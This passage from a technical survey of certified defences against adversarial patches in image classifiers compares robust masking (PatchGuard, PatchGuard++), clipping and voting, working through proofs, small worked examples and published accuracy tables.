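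3. It divides that sum by the class's total evidence and deletes the window if the share exceeds $T$.
4. It adds up the evidence that remains.

The prediction is the class with the largest remaining sum. By default $T$ is 0, so masking removes a window from every class with any evidence, even on a clean image. The window removed can differ between classes.

For example, take a map that is a single row of ten locations, and a patch that can corrupt two neighbouring ones:

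| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for "dog" | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| Evidence for "cat" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

With $T = 0$, masking removes locations 4 and 5 for "dog" and locations 9 and 10 for "cat". This leaves "dog" with 30 points and "cat" with 9, so the prediction is "dog".

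Suppose the patch corrupts locations 4 and 5, erasing the evidence for "dog" there and giving "cat" 50 points at each. A plain sum would predict "cat" by 114 to 30. Robust masking removes the two corrupted locations from the evidence for "cat", which leaves 14. "Dog" loses its strongest remaining window, locations 6 and 7, and drops from 30 to 17, so the prediction is still "dog".

### The attacker's dilemma

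A more careful attacker could try to avoid the mask. If the patch gives "cat" only 5 points in total, locations 9 and 10 remain the strongest window for "cat" with 6 points, and the rule deletes those instead. The patch's 5 points still count, but "cat" ends with 14 + 5 − 6 = 13 points, one fewer than in the crude attack.

Xiang and Mittal (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe a dilemma for the attacker. Large malicious values are masked, while values small enough to escape the mask are too weak to change the prediction. This dilemma can be turned into a proof because it limits a wrong class's final score whatever the attacker writes into the window.

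### An upper bound for a wrong class

Let $t$ be the evidence for a wrong class outside the corrupted window, which the attacker cannot change. Let $e$ be the evidence that the attacker puts inside it, and $d$ the evidence in the window that the rule deletes, with $d = 0$ if it deletes nothing. The final score is $s = t + e - d$, and the claim is that

$$s \;\le\; \frac{t}{1 - T} .$$

There are four cases.

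Exact detection: the rule deletes the corrupted window itself. Then $d = e$ and $s = t$.

In a wrong detection, the rule deletes a window that does not overlap the corrupted one. Because the rule always picks the strongest window, $d \ge e$ and $s \le t$.

In partial detection, the deleted window overlaps the corrupted one. Let $q_1$ be the clean evidence that the rule deletes, $q_2$ the corrupted evidence that it deletes, and $q_3$ the corrupted evidence that it misses. Then $e = q_2 + q_3$ and $d = q_1 + q_2$. The deleted window is again at least as strong as the corrupted one, so $q_1 \ge q_3$ and $s = t + q_3 - q_1 \le t$.

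If nothing is detected, no window holds more than a share $T$ of the total, so $e/(t + e) \le T$, which gives $e \le tT/(1 - T)$. Nothing is subtracted, so $s = t + e \le t/(1 - T)$.

The threshold therefore matters only when the rule deletes nothing. With $T = 0$, the rule deletes nothing only if the class has no evidence, and the bound is $t$. A threshold of 0.5 doubles the bound, because the attacker can add as much evidence as the class already has without triggering the mask.

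The result does not depend on the size of $e$, so PatchGuard can leave positive logits without an upper bound, whereas clipping needs one for its certificate.

### A lower bound for the true class

The attacker can also lower the true class's score, but the rule raises negative evidence to zero, so the patch cannot directly reduce that class's evidence below zero anywhere in the corrupted window.

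The true class then loses evidence a second time. Because the true class is unknown, the rule deletes a window from every class, including the true one. The corrupted window is now empty for that class, so the mask removes clean evidence elsewhere. With BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, the true class can lose 36 locations to the patch and another 36 to its own mask, or about 11% of the map. A rival class can keep all its evidence outside the corrupted window.

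Write $v_{i,c}$ for the evidence at location $i$ for class $c$ after negative values have gone to zero. With $T = 0$, a clean image with true class $y$ has a certificate if

$$\sum_{i \notin R} v_{i,y} \;-\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i \in Q \setminus R} v_{i,y} \;>\; \sum_{i \notin R} v_{i,c} \quad \text{for every window } R \text{ and every } c \neq y .$$

The left side is the true class's evidence after both losses, and the right side is the most evidence a rival class can have. For a higher threshold $T$, the published check divides the right side by $1 - T$ and subtracts the second term on the left only if that window's share of the remaining evidence exceeds $T$.

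This certificate is location-aware because it checks every position of the corrupted window. With $T = 0$, it is also as tight as the attacker model allows, because an attacker who controls the evidence in $R$ can set it to zero for the true class and to huge values for a rival, so that both scores reach their limits at once. A real patch may not be able to do this.

Unlike the condition above, the published algorithm counts ties as certified, because it rejects an image only if a rival's upper limit is greater than the true class's lower limit. The row of ten locations contains such a tie. If the patch covers locations 3 and 4, "dog" has 31 points left and loses 16 of them to its mask, leaving 15, while "cat" has nothing at those locations and keeps all 15 of its points. "Dog" stays ahead at the other eight positions, so the published check certifies the image. But a defence that gives ties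 to the class listed first would return "cat" if that label came before "dog". Logits have so many decimal places that they rarely tie, so this should not affect the reported results. The strict inequality does matter for votes, because they are whole numbers and can easily tie.

There is a more serious gap when the threshold $T$ is above zero. The published lower limit rests on the assumption that an attacker can harm the true class only by removing its evidence, but adding evidence can also harm it by triggering a mask that would otherwise not apply. Suppose twelve locations in a row each give 10 points to the true class and 7 to a rival, the patch corrupts two neighbours, and $T$ is 0.25. Outside the corrupted window the true class has 100 points, and no window holds more than 20% of them. This is below $T$, so the check subtracts nothing, compares 100 with the rival's limit of 70/0.75,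 or about 93, and passes the image.

The attacker can still win. The patch sets the true class's evidence to 0 at one corrupted location and to 30 at the other. The second location and its clean neighbour now hold 40 of 130 points, or 31%, so the rule deletes both and leaves 90. The patch also gives the rival 22 points, which is 24% of its new total of 92 and too little to trigger the mask. The rival wins 92 to 90. With $T = 0$, the setting used for PatchGuard's main results, the check always subtracts the strongest remaining window, so this attack cannot beat it.

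### Why deletion costs little on clean images

Deleting the strongest evidence for every class could lower accuracy on clean images, because the true class's strongest window probably lies on the object. Xiang and colleagues tested this on an ordinary BagNet-17 by deleting each possible window of a given size in turn, using the same window for all classes, and classifying what remained.

| Deleted window | ImageNette: images with a wrong prediction for at least one window | ImageNette: windows that change the prediction | CIFAR-10: images with a wrong prediction for at least one window | CIFAR-10: windows that change the prediction |
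|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | – | 14.6% | – |
| 2 × 2 | 5.1% | 0.05% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 6.1% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 1.1% |
| 6 × 6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 27.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 × 8 | 8.5% | 0.7% | 29.0% | 3.7% |

Deleting a 6 by 6 window lowers accuracy, averaged over all positions, only from 95.9% to 95.8% on ImageNette and from 85.4% to 84.7% on CIFAR-10. This average understates how much robust masking can reduce accuracy, because masking deletes the window whose removal most lowers the true class's score, rather than a random one. The share of images with at least one harmful window is more informative. For 6 by 6 windows, that share is about 3 percentage points above the ordinary error rate on ImageNette and 12 points above it on CIFAR-10.

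Robust masking should do better than these figures indicate, because it removes a rival class's own strongest window, while the test removes only the rival's evidence that lies in the true class's window. With masks for a 32-pixel patch, PatchGuard's clean accuracy on ImageNette was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% for the plain network, although a further round of training with masks helped.

CIFAR-10 is harder because the correct label can depend on a few locations with large logits, and one window may contain most of them. This dependence on a few locations also made CIFAR-10 sensitive to clipping.

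Masking also adds little time per image. Xiang and colleagues measured an extra 4.5 milliseconds for BagNet-17, which takes 12.1 milliseconds without masking, and an extra 16.5 milliseconds for the much slower network that classifies 25-pixel bands.

### The threshold that is best left at zero

A threshold seems a good way to avoid unnecessary deletions, since the rule then deletes a window for a class only if that window looks suspiciously strong. Xiang and colleagues varied the threshold for BagNet-17, with patches covering 2% of the pixels on ImageNette and 2.4% on CIFAR-10. The "false detections" are clean images on which the rule finds a window to delete.

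| $T$ | ImageNette: clean | ImageNette: certified | ImageNette: false detections | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: certified | CIFAR-10: false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 100% | 84.5% | 47.3% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 79.9% | 22.9% | 80.5% | 14.8% | 31.2% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 68.0% | 0.7% | 85.1% | 14.3% | 0.08% |
| 0.6 | 95.5% | 38.7% | 0.05% | 85.2% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
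| 0.8 | 95.5% | 6.2% | 0% | 85.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 0% | 0% | 85.2% | 0% | 0% |

(For CIFAR-10 with $T = 0$, the main results of the same work give a clean accuracy of 83.9% instead of 84.5%.)

Masking a window in every clean image ($T = 0$) certifies the most images. On ImageNette, it lowers clean accuracy by only 0.5 points compared with never masking, which provides no certificate. Certified accuracy falls at higher thresholds because, as the lemma shows, the limit on the evidence for a rival class rises. Compared with $T = 0$, the limit is a quarter higher at $T = 0.2$, two thirds higher at 0.4 and five times as high at 0.8. True certified accuracy at the intermediate thresholds may be even lower than reported, because the published check can certify images whose classification an attacker could change.

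On both datasets, clean accuracy is lowest at a threshold of $T = 0.2$, not at $T = 0$. The rule masks a window from every class at $T = 0$ and from hardly any above 0.4, but at 0.2 it masks some classes and not others. The true class's evidence is probably more concentrated because much of it comes from the object, while evidence for a wrong class may be weak and spread across the whole background. An intermediate threshold would then remove a window from the true class but not from the wrong one.

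### Masks larger than the patch

A defender who does not know the patch size has to choose a large mask. On ImageNette, enlarging the mask to cover patches of 4.5% of the pixels instead of 1% lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, although by the window formula the larger mask removes 8 by 8 locations instead of 5 by 5.

Using a mask larger than necessary lowered certified accuracy more on CIFAR-10. Against patches of 2 by 2 pixels, a mask of the right size certified 63.8% of images, while a mask made for 8 by 8 pixels certified 52.8%. Clean accuracy fell much less, from 84.5% to 83.3%. The larger drop in certified accuracy fits the deletion test, in which CIFAR-10 images depended more on single windows.

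These figures rely on the more careful proof for oversized masks. The ordinary proof assumes that the patch fills the whole mask, so it subtracts two large windows from the true class. The careful proof subtracts a small window for the patch and a large one for the mask. A rival still loses a large window, because the rule deletes its strongest one, which must be at least as strong as any large window that covers the patch. When the mask covers the patch, the rival therefore also loses some clean evidence around it. If $m$ is the most clean evidence that a covering window contains outside the patch's own window, the rival's limit with $T = 0$ falls from $t$ to $t - m$.

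The mask can also match the patch's shape, because the window formula applies separately to width and height. Xiang and colleagues tried nine rectangles of 2,112 to 2,304 pixels, from 16 by 144 to 144 by 16. Certified accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 80.7% on ImageNette and between 11.7% and 15.3% on ImageNet. Shape therefore matters far less than it does for column voting, but each test used a mask fitted to the rectangle, so the defender had to know the shape in advance. The variant mentioned earlier, which deletes each class's strongest single locations, would not require this knowledge.

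Masking remained useful on ImageNette even against a 96 by 96 pixel patch, which covers 18% of the image and can hide the whole object. The mask then removes a 14 by 14 block of the 26 by 26 locations. Clean accuracy was 91.1% and certified accuracy was 50.7%, although the true class can lose up to 392 of its 676 locations in the proof. At 192 by 192 pixels, the mask covers the entire map, so the prediction is only a guess.

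### PatchGuard++: trying every mask

Robust masking has to locate the corrupted evidence. PatchGuard++, the detection method described earlier, avoids this by deleting every window in turn, for all classes at once, and checking for a confident prediction that differs from the one on the full feature map.

A prediction is "confident" if its predicted class has a confidence above a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it abstains, so that an uncertain result does not cause a false alert. If any prediction abstains on the clean image, the image has no certificate, because an abstaining prediction could not expose a wrong label.

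This certificate is easier to satisfy than the one for robust masking, because the true class loses one window instead of two. In the row of ten locations, deleting locations 3 and 4 leaves "dog" ahead by 31 to 15, whereas the comparison for the recovery certificate was a tie. Deleting any other window also leaves "dog" ahead.

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of comparing predictions under different masks, which they placed on the image itself. They had to run the network again for each mask, which was infeasible on ImageNet. PatchGuard++ runs the network once and deletes windows from the resulting feature map. BagNet-33 with a 32-pixel patch has 17 by 17 = 289 windows to try, and each requires only a new sum. On CIFAR-10, Xiang and Mittal put the computation needed for Minority Reports at about 100 times that of their own method.

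They evaluated PatchGuard++ against patches of 2% of the pixels, or 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Method | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust masking, BagNet-17 (recovery) | 95.0%, 86.7% | 54.6%, 26.0% | 83.9%, 47.3% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.8$ | 96.9%, 87.7% | 62.9%, 28.0% | 84.8%, 68.9% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.7$ | 96.6%, 90.2% | 62.7%, 32.0% | 82.5%, 71.7% |
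| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.6$ | 96.1%, 91.8% | 62.1%, 35.5% | 80.2%, 74.3% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.5$ | 95.3%, 92.9% | 60.9%, 39.0% | 78.0%, 76.3% |

Lowering $\tau$ lets more predictions count, which produces more certificates and more false alerts. Clean accuracy here evidently counts a false alert as an error, since it changes with $\tau$ while the labels do not. At $\tau = 0$, clean and certified accuracy would be equal, because an image would then have a certificate exactly when it was correctly labelled without an alert. On CIFAR-10, they are already within 2 points of each other at $\tau = 0.5$. On ImageNet, $\tau = 0.3$ gave 56.1% clean and 45.4% certified accuracy.

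Part of PatchGuard++'s advantage over robust masking comes from BagNet-33, whose larger receptive field raises clean accuracy. With the same network, robust masking reached 96.3% clean and 86.0% certified accuracy on ImageNette, so PatchGuard++ certifies about 6 points more at nearly equal clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust masking with this network had 89.0% clean accuracy, higher than any PatchGuard++ setting in the table, but only 42.7% certified accuracy.

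### What a guarantee of detection gives up

Certified detection, unlike recovery, lets a patch change the label as long as the defence raises an alert. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines the guarantee to also allow alerts on patched images whose label has not changed.

An attacker can exploit both freedoms to stop the system from giving an answer. The 39.0% that PatchGuard++ certifies on ImageNet is therefore the share of images on which a patch cannot cause a wrong label without an alert. The 26.0% for robust masking is the share on which the defence still returns the right label despite a patch. Which guarantee is more useful depends on whether the system can respond safely to an alert.

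In *PatchCensor*, Huang, Ma and Li (2021) still argue for alerts, because they would rather a driver-assistance system warn the driver than return an imprecise answer. They attribute the remaining weakness of PatchGuard++ to its small receptive fields, which prevent it from using the image as a whole. They report 67.1% certified and 81.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet with 2% patches for their own detector, which hides regions from a vision transformer.

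That clean accuracy is the same as the undefended transformer's, so it apparently ignores false alerts. Zhou and colleagues describe such detectors as using the same test to certify an image and to decide whether to raise an alert. About 15% of clean images would then be labelled correctly but also trigger a false alert. Counting these as errors, as PatchGuard++ does, would lower clean accuracy to 67.1%. That is still above PatchGuard++'s best clean accuracy of 62.9%, and the certified accuracy is more than twice what PatchGuard++ achieved at that setting.

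CrossCert tries to combine the two guarantees. It runs two recovery defences, returns the label from one, and checks it against the label from the other. If both certify the same label on a clean image, no patch can make them disagree, so the system can return the right label without an alert. Zhou and colleagues call such an image certifiably unwavering. With a vision transformer, up to 44.68% of ImageNet images and 78.75% of CIFAR-10 images met this condition. For other images, CrossCert can still guarantee an alert if no single patch could make both defences return the same wrong label.

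## The three rules on the same evidence

Xiang and colleagues point out that clipping and majority voting are special cases of their masking algorithm. PatchGuard has three adjustable parts: the type of evidence (logits, confidences or votes), the range to which it clips that evidence, and the threshold $T$, the share of a class's evidence that a window must exceed before PatchGuard deletes it. If the evidence is non-negative, setting $T = 1$ turns deletion off, because no window can hold more than all of a class's evidence. PatchGuard then simply sums the evidence for each class.

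That sum gives Clipped BagNet when it runs over logits passed through that method's tanh curve. Adding 1 to every value makes them all positive without changing any class's lead over another. The sum gives Levine and Feizi's column voting when it runs over the votes of vertical bands, because the class with the highest average vote also has the most votes. Xiang and colleagues count BagCert as another instance.

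The reduction applies to the rules but not to their certificates. Masking limits the evidence for a wrong class to at most $t/(1-T)$, where $t$ is that class's evidence outside the corrupted window. This bound goes to infinity as $T$ approaches 1. A clipped sum or a vote still has a certificate because its evidence is capped, and the masking bound does not depend on that cap.

One proof covers all three rules if $T = 0$. The worst-case score map of Metzen and Yatsura works for any monotone rule in which a class's total depends only on that class's scores. As future work for BagCert, they mention a rule that detects and masks, and masking with $T = 0$ already meets their conditions. A class's total is then the sum of its evidence minus the evidence in its strongest window. Raising the evidence at one location raises the strongest window's evidence by no more than it raises the sum, so the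 total never falls. In the worst-case map, the corrupted window holds the highest possible evidence for a rival. Masking removes that window and leaves only the rival's evidence outside it, as in the masking certificate.

With $T$ above 0, masking is no longer monotone, which is what the attack on the published check for higher thresholds exploited.

### Why masking certifies at least as many images

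Suppose clipping and masking use the same local evidence, with every value between 0 and a ceiling $b$. Suppose also that the patch corrupts one window $R$ of $k$ locations, and that $T = 0$. Both certificates then depend on the true class's lead over each rival class in the evidence outside $R$.

Clipping needs this lead to exceed $kb$. Masking needs it to exceed the evidence in the true class's best remaining window,

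$$M_R = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i \in Q \setminus R} v_{i,y} \;\le\; kb ,$$

where $v_{i,y}$ is the evidence at location $i$ for the true class $y$. The inequality holds because $Q$ contains $k$ locations with at most $b$ each. Any lead above $kb$ is therefore also above $M_R$, so masking certifies every image that the clipped sum certifies. Votes are the case $b = 1$, so the same is true of voting. It is also true of Levine and Feizi's count-only check, which is harder to pass than the location-aware one.

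This comparison of clipping and masking follows from their published certificates and covers only certification. If clipping certifies an image, masking also labels it correctly. On images that clipping does not certify, masking can return a wrong label where a clipped sum returns the right one, so masking may have lower clean accuracy.

The rules must also be compared on the same evidence, because the type of evidence greatly affects the results. Published comparisons rarely do this. On ImageNette, with patches of 2% of the pixels, Xiang and colleagues certified 86.7% of images by masking BagNet-17's logits, but only 74.1% by masking its votes. For the network that classifies bands, masking votes did better, with 79.4% certified against 68.9% for logits. They attribute this reversal to training, since BagNet is trained with averaged logits and the band classifier is not.

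Masking's gain depends on the gap between $M_R$ and $kb$. With votes, there is no gap if every vote in some remaining window is for the true class, which is likely when the object is much larger than the patch. Xiang and colleagues use the earlier row of eleven votes to illustrate masking's advantage, but location-aware voting also certifies that image, so the example shows the value of trying each window more than the value of masking.

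### Three rows of eight locations

Small examples show the differences between the rules more clearly. Each map below is a row of eight locations, the patch can corrupt two neighbouring ones, and A is the true class. In a majority vote, each location counts as one vote for the class with more evidence there.

| Example | Evidence for A | Evidence for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
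| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 9, 8, 1, 2, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 2, 2 |

In example 1, the evidence for A is strong but scattered. Any two neighbours include exactly one 5, so the patch can erase 5 of A's 20 points and A's own mask removes another 5. A keeps 10 points and B has at most 6, so masking certifies the image.

The vote is a 4–4 tie. Clipping labels the image correctly with any ceiling above 2, but no ceiling gives a certificate. For a ceiling $b$ between 1 and 5, A leads by $3b - 6$ outside the window and needs a lead of more than $2b$, which would require $b > 6$. For a ceiling of 5 or more, the lead stays at 9, but A needs at least 10. Clipping has to allow for two neighbouring locations that both lose 5 points for A, although no two neighbours hold that much. A vote with a threshold would give a certificate. If a location votes for a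 class only when its evidence is at least 3, A gets four votes and B gets none. A then leads by 3 outside any window and needs more than 2.

Example 2 has weak, evenly spread evidence for A and one extreme value for B. A plain sum picks B, 30 to 14. Majority voting picks A, 7 to 1. Outside the worst patch window, A still leads the vote 5 to 1, and certification requires a lead of more than 2. With clipping at 2, A leads by 8 outside the worst window, and certification requires a lead of more than 4. Voting and clipping therefore both certify the image.

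Masking the raw logits returns A on the clean map because it deletes the 30 points at location 8, which are B's only evidence. But this rule has no certificate, and an attacker can use B's clean evidence to win. The patch erases A's evidence at locations 1 and 2 and gives B a total of 31 points there. That window is now B's strongest, so the rule masks it instead of the outlier, and B keeps the 30 points at location 8. A has 10 points left and loses 4 to its mask, so B wins by 30 to 6.

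Masking after clipping at 2 avoids this, because B's outlier shrinks to 2 points and A keeps at least 6. This is consistent with the general result, which holds only when masking uses the clipped evidence. Any clipping ceiling between 3 and 6 lets masking certify both examples.

In example 3, the image is clean and its correct label is A, but most of A's evidence lies in one place. An undefended network, which uses the plain sum, would label it correctly, by 22 to 12. All three rules wrongly give B. B wins the vote by 5 to 3, and clipping at 3 puts B ahead by 12 to 11. Masking removes locations 3 and 4, where A has 17 points and B has 4, which leaves B ahead by 8 to 5.

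Raising the ceiling to 4 would restore the correct label, by 13 to 12, but would not certify it. A patch over locations 3 and 4 leaves B ahead by 11 to 5 at the other six locations, and no ceiling reverses that lead.

Certification therefore depends on how the true class's evidence is distributed. Masking works well when a few scattered locations hold strong evidence, and voting works well when many locations hold weak evidence. None of the rules can certify an image if most of the evidence fits inside one window, since the patch may cover that window.

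Training can spread the evidence for a class across more of the image. After ordinary training, Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet-17 for another 20 epochs (passes over the training data) while masking the 6 by 6 window that most supports the true class, so the network had to learn to recognise the object from what was left. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3% to 26.0% against patches of 2% of the pixels. Both results use the masking rule, so the gain came entirely from the change in the evidence.

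### What each rule must know beforehand

Clipping needs a ceiling and voting needs a condition for casting a vote, but both use the patch size only to compute the certificate. A defender who later learns of larger patches can therefore recompute the certificates without changing any prediction. However, the best ceiling may depend on the patch size, because the required lead $kb$ grows with both the ceiling and the patch size.

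Masking also needs the window's size and shape to make the prediction, as do defences that mask the image itself. In the *Minority Reports Defense*, the mask is two pixels wider and taller than the largest expected patch, so a 5 by 5 patch requires a 7 by 7 mask. With this margin, nine neighbouring mask positions each cover the whole patch, and the defence checks whether the predictions from those positions agree. For a patch of another known shape, the mask is the union of nine copies of that shape, shifted by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically.

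Underestimating the patch size is especially harmful to masking without a ceiling. Suppose the mask covers two locations and the patch corrupts three. The attacker can give a wrong class a million points at each corrupted location, and a million points remain after masking. With clipping, each extra corrupted location reduces the true class's lead by at most $2b$, because the true class can lose $b$ points while a rival gains $b$. An image with a large lead may therefore still be classified correctly when the patch is somewhat larger than expected. Adding a ceiling to masking gives it some of the same tolerance.

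A defender who is uncertain about the patch can also search more regions, such as windows of several shapes or pairs of windows. With $T = 0$, the bound on a wrong class holds as long as the corrupted region is among those searched. However, the true class then loses the strongest of all these regions, so a wider search generally lowers the number of certificates.

### Several patches

Xiang and colleagues describe three ways to handle several patches. The simplest is to treat them as one patch large enough to contain them all. Two 32-pixel squares side by side form a rectangle of 64 by 32 pixels, which can corrupt 10 by 6 = 60 of BagNet-17's 676 locations. But if they lie in opposite corners, the rectangle covers the whole image, so nothing can be certified.

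Another is the variant mentioned earlier, which deletes each class's strongest individual locations. If the rule deletes at least as many locations as the patches can corrupt, the limit on a wrong class stays the same however many patches there are, but the true class loses more evidence. In example 1, a single patch erases one 5 and the rule then deletes two more, which leaves A with 5 points, and B wins with 6. Deleting a window left A with 10, so switching to this variant to protect against scattered patches loses the certificate against a single patch on this image.

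The remaining option is to use voting or clipping and count the corrupted locations from all patches together. Two separate 32-pixel patches can corrupt up to 72 of BagNet-17's locations, so the count-only check requires a lead of more than 144 votes.

Deleting $k$ individual locations still certifies every image that a clipped sum certifies against any $k$ corrupted locations, because the deleted locations hold at most $kb$ points. The advantage of clipping and voting here is that the defender can make a prediction without first fixing the number of corrupted locations.

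Masking would treat two patches more exactly if it searched pairs of windows, an option Xiang and colleagues do not list. BagNet-17 has 441 windows for a 32-pixel patch, which makes 97,461 pairs if both patches may occupy the same window. Each pair needs only sums over the feature map, but masking would have to search all the pairs for every class.

Splitting a patch into smaller ones also makes it more dangerous, because every piece affects receptive fields that extend beyond its edges. Four 16-pixel squares have the same area as one 32-pixel square. In BagNet-17, each small square can corrupt 4 by 4 locations, so the four can corrupt 64 in total, while the large square can corrupt 36. A limit on the total number of patch pixels is therefore not enough for a certificate.

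### Why DetectorGuard clips

Xiang and Mittal chose clipping over masking for DetectorGuard, which protects object detectors. These detectors draw a box around each object in an image, and a patch can make them miss one. DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a BagNet-33 with secure aggregation. The BagNet classifies windows of its feature map and marks those that appear to contain an object. If it marks a cluster of locations where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

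To guarantee that an object cannot disappear unnoticed, the defender needs only a lower bound on the BagNet's score for it. Adding evidence for another kind of object would not help the attacker, because a high score for any object counts as a sign that something is there. Masking's main benefit, limiting the score of a wrong class, is therefore irrelevant here, and masking still deletes evidence for the real object.

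In Example 1, clipping at 0 without masking leaves A with at least 15 points under attack, whereas masking guarantees only 10. In general, masking lowers this bound by $M_R$, so clipping at 0 never gives a worse bound. Xiang and Mittal cite this looser bound as a reason to avoid masking, along with masking's slightly higher computation and limited robustness against several patches.

The test of this choice used a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, so that only the BagNet part affected the results. It measured certified recall, the share of objects that no 32 by 32 pixel patch can hide without triggering an alert. The images came from PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, and from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for self-driving cars.

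| Dataset | Rule | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch over object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | clipping | 28.6% | 20.7% | 8.3% |
| PASCAL VOC | masking | 26.2% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| MS COCO | clipping | 11.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| MS COCO | masking | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| KITTI | clipping | 31.6% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| KITTI | masking | 17.4% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

Clipping had higher certified recall than masking in all nine comparisons. On KITTI, though, masking raised false alerts on fewer clean images, 1.1% compared with 1.5% for clipping. DetectorGuard can trade false alerts for certified recall by changing the score at which it marks an object, so part of the large gap on KITTI may come from a stricter setting for masking. On the other two datasets, clipping also raised fewer false alerts.

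Testing every combination of positions for two patches would have taken too much computation. A 32-pixel patch has about 148,000 positions on a 416-pixel image, so two patches have more than ten billion combinations. Even on the feature map there are about 1.4 million. Xiang and Mittal therefore tried a sixteenth of the combinations on 50 PASCAL VOC images, so the true certified recall may be lower than they measured.

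| Patches | Total pixels | Most locations corrupted | Certified recall, close | Certified recall, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 64 | 22.4% | 8.7% |
| Two of 24 × 24 | 1,152 | 98 | 18.6% | 3.1% |
| Two of 16 × 16 | 512 | 72 | 19.3% | 5.0% |

The third column is calculated from the window formula, using BagNet-33's receptive field of 33 pixels and stride of 8. It shows why two 16-pixel patches do more damage than one 32-pixel patch with twice their combined area. Certified recall for patches far from the object was 27.3% in every case, presumably because these patches hardly affect the evidence for the object.

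Xiang and Mittal argue that several patches have much effect only if they are close to the object, and therefore to one another, so a defender could treat them as one larger patch. They also conclude that two 24-pixel patches are more effective than one 32-pixel patch only when placed over the object. But their figures also show a drop for patches close to the object, although the size of that drop is uncertain with 50 images.

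### Patch shape

In a network with square receptive fields $r$ pixels wide and a stride of 1, a patch $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high can corrupt $(w + r - 1)(h + r - 1)$ locations. Of two rectangles with the same area, the more elongated one can corrupt more locations because it has a longer perimeter.

BagCert's best CIFAR-10 model has a receptive field of 7 pixels and a map of 32 by 32 locations. A patch 6 pixels wide and 4 high can corrupt 12 × 10 = 120 locations (12%), while one 24 pixels wide and 1 high can corrupt 30 × 7 = 210 (21%). Metzen and Yatsura found that the model certified at least 40% of images for every rectangular patch shape with an area of 24 pixels.

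The reported certified accuracy of column voting fell to almost 0% against patches of 24 by 1 and 12 by 2 pixels. With bands 4 pixels wide, the wider patch touches 24 + 4 − 1 = 27 of the 32 bands, so the required lead is 54 votes, more than the 32 available. The patch 12 pixels wide touches 15 bands and requires a lead of 30, so the vote must be almost unanimous. The 24 by 1 patch touches only four bands when turned upright, which lowers the required lead to 8, half of what a 5 by 5 square requires.

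The weakness comes from the bands, not the voting, since BagCert also votes. Masking the bands does not remove it either, because the mask would have to cover the same 27 bands. Metzen and Yatsura see no reason for an attacker to use only square patches, so they do not consider either method a general defence against patches. Horizontal bands have the same weakness against tall, narrow patches.

The window formula helps explain why shape made so little difference to BagNet-17 when the mask fitted the patch. A 48 by 48 pixel square corrupts 64 locations, and a 16 by 144 pixel rectangle of the same area corrupts 80.

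If the defender does not know whether the rectangle is upright or horizontal, a single mask covering both orientations would have to span 20 by 20 locations, or 59% of the map. Searching upright and horizontal windows separately would keep each mask at 80 locations. With clipping or voting, the defender runs the certificate for each orientation and certifies the image if both succeed.

The table compares the rules, with masking at $T = 0$ and without a ceiling.

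| Rule | Keeps | Discards | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Evidence from every location, up to the ceiling | Any strength above the ceiling | A ceiling that suits the network; patch size and shape only for the certificate |
| Voting | Which classes each location supports | How strongly it supports them | A suitable condition for casting a vote; patch size and shape only for the certificate |
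| Masking | Positive evidence outside each class's strongest window, at full strength | The strongest window for every class, including the true one | A mask that covers every corrupted location, chosen before the prediction |

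## Measured clean and certified accuracy

The main measurements of clipping, voting and masking date from 2020 and 2021, and each tests a complete defence with its own network, training and certificate. The results are low by current standards. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists defences that certify more than 60% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, over twice the best figure in the table below. But the older papers include enough side experiments to roughly separate the effect of the aggregation rule from the effects of the network and its training.

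### Results from 2020 and 2021

Each cell shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The patch covers 2% of the pixels on ImageNet and ImageNette, and 2.4% (5 by 5 pixels) on CIFAR-10. "Bands" is Levine and Feizi's band classifier.

| Rule | Network | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | BagNet-17 | 54.6, 26.0 | 95.0, 86.7 | 83.9, 47.3 |
| Masking | bands | 43.6, 15.7 | 92.1, 79.9 | 84.6, 57.7 |
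| Clipping | Clipped BagNet | 49.5, 7.1 | 94.9, 60.9 | 84.2, 9.3 |
| Voting | bands | 44.4, 14.0 | 92.1, 79.1 | 83.9, 56.2 |
| Voting | BagCert | 45.3, 22.9 | – | 86, 60 |

The first four rows come from Xiang and colleagues. The last comes from Metzen and Yatsura, except for BagCert's clean accuracy on ImageNet, which Xiang and colleagues report in PatchCURE. Masked BagNet has the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNette. BagCert has the highest on CIFAR-10, where masked BagNet scores lower than both defences that use bands.

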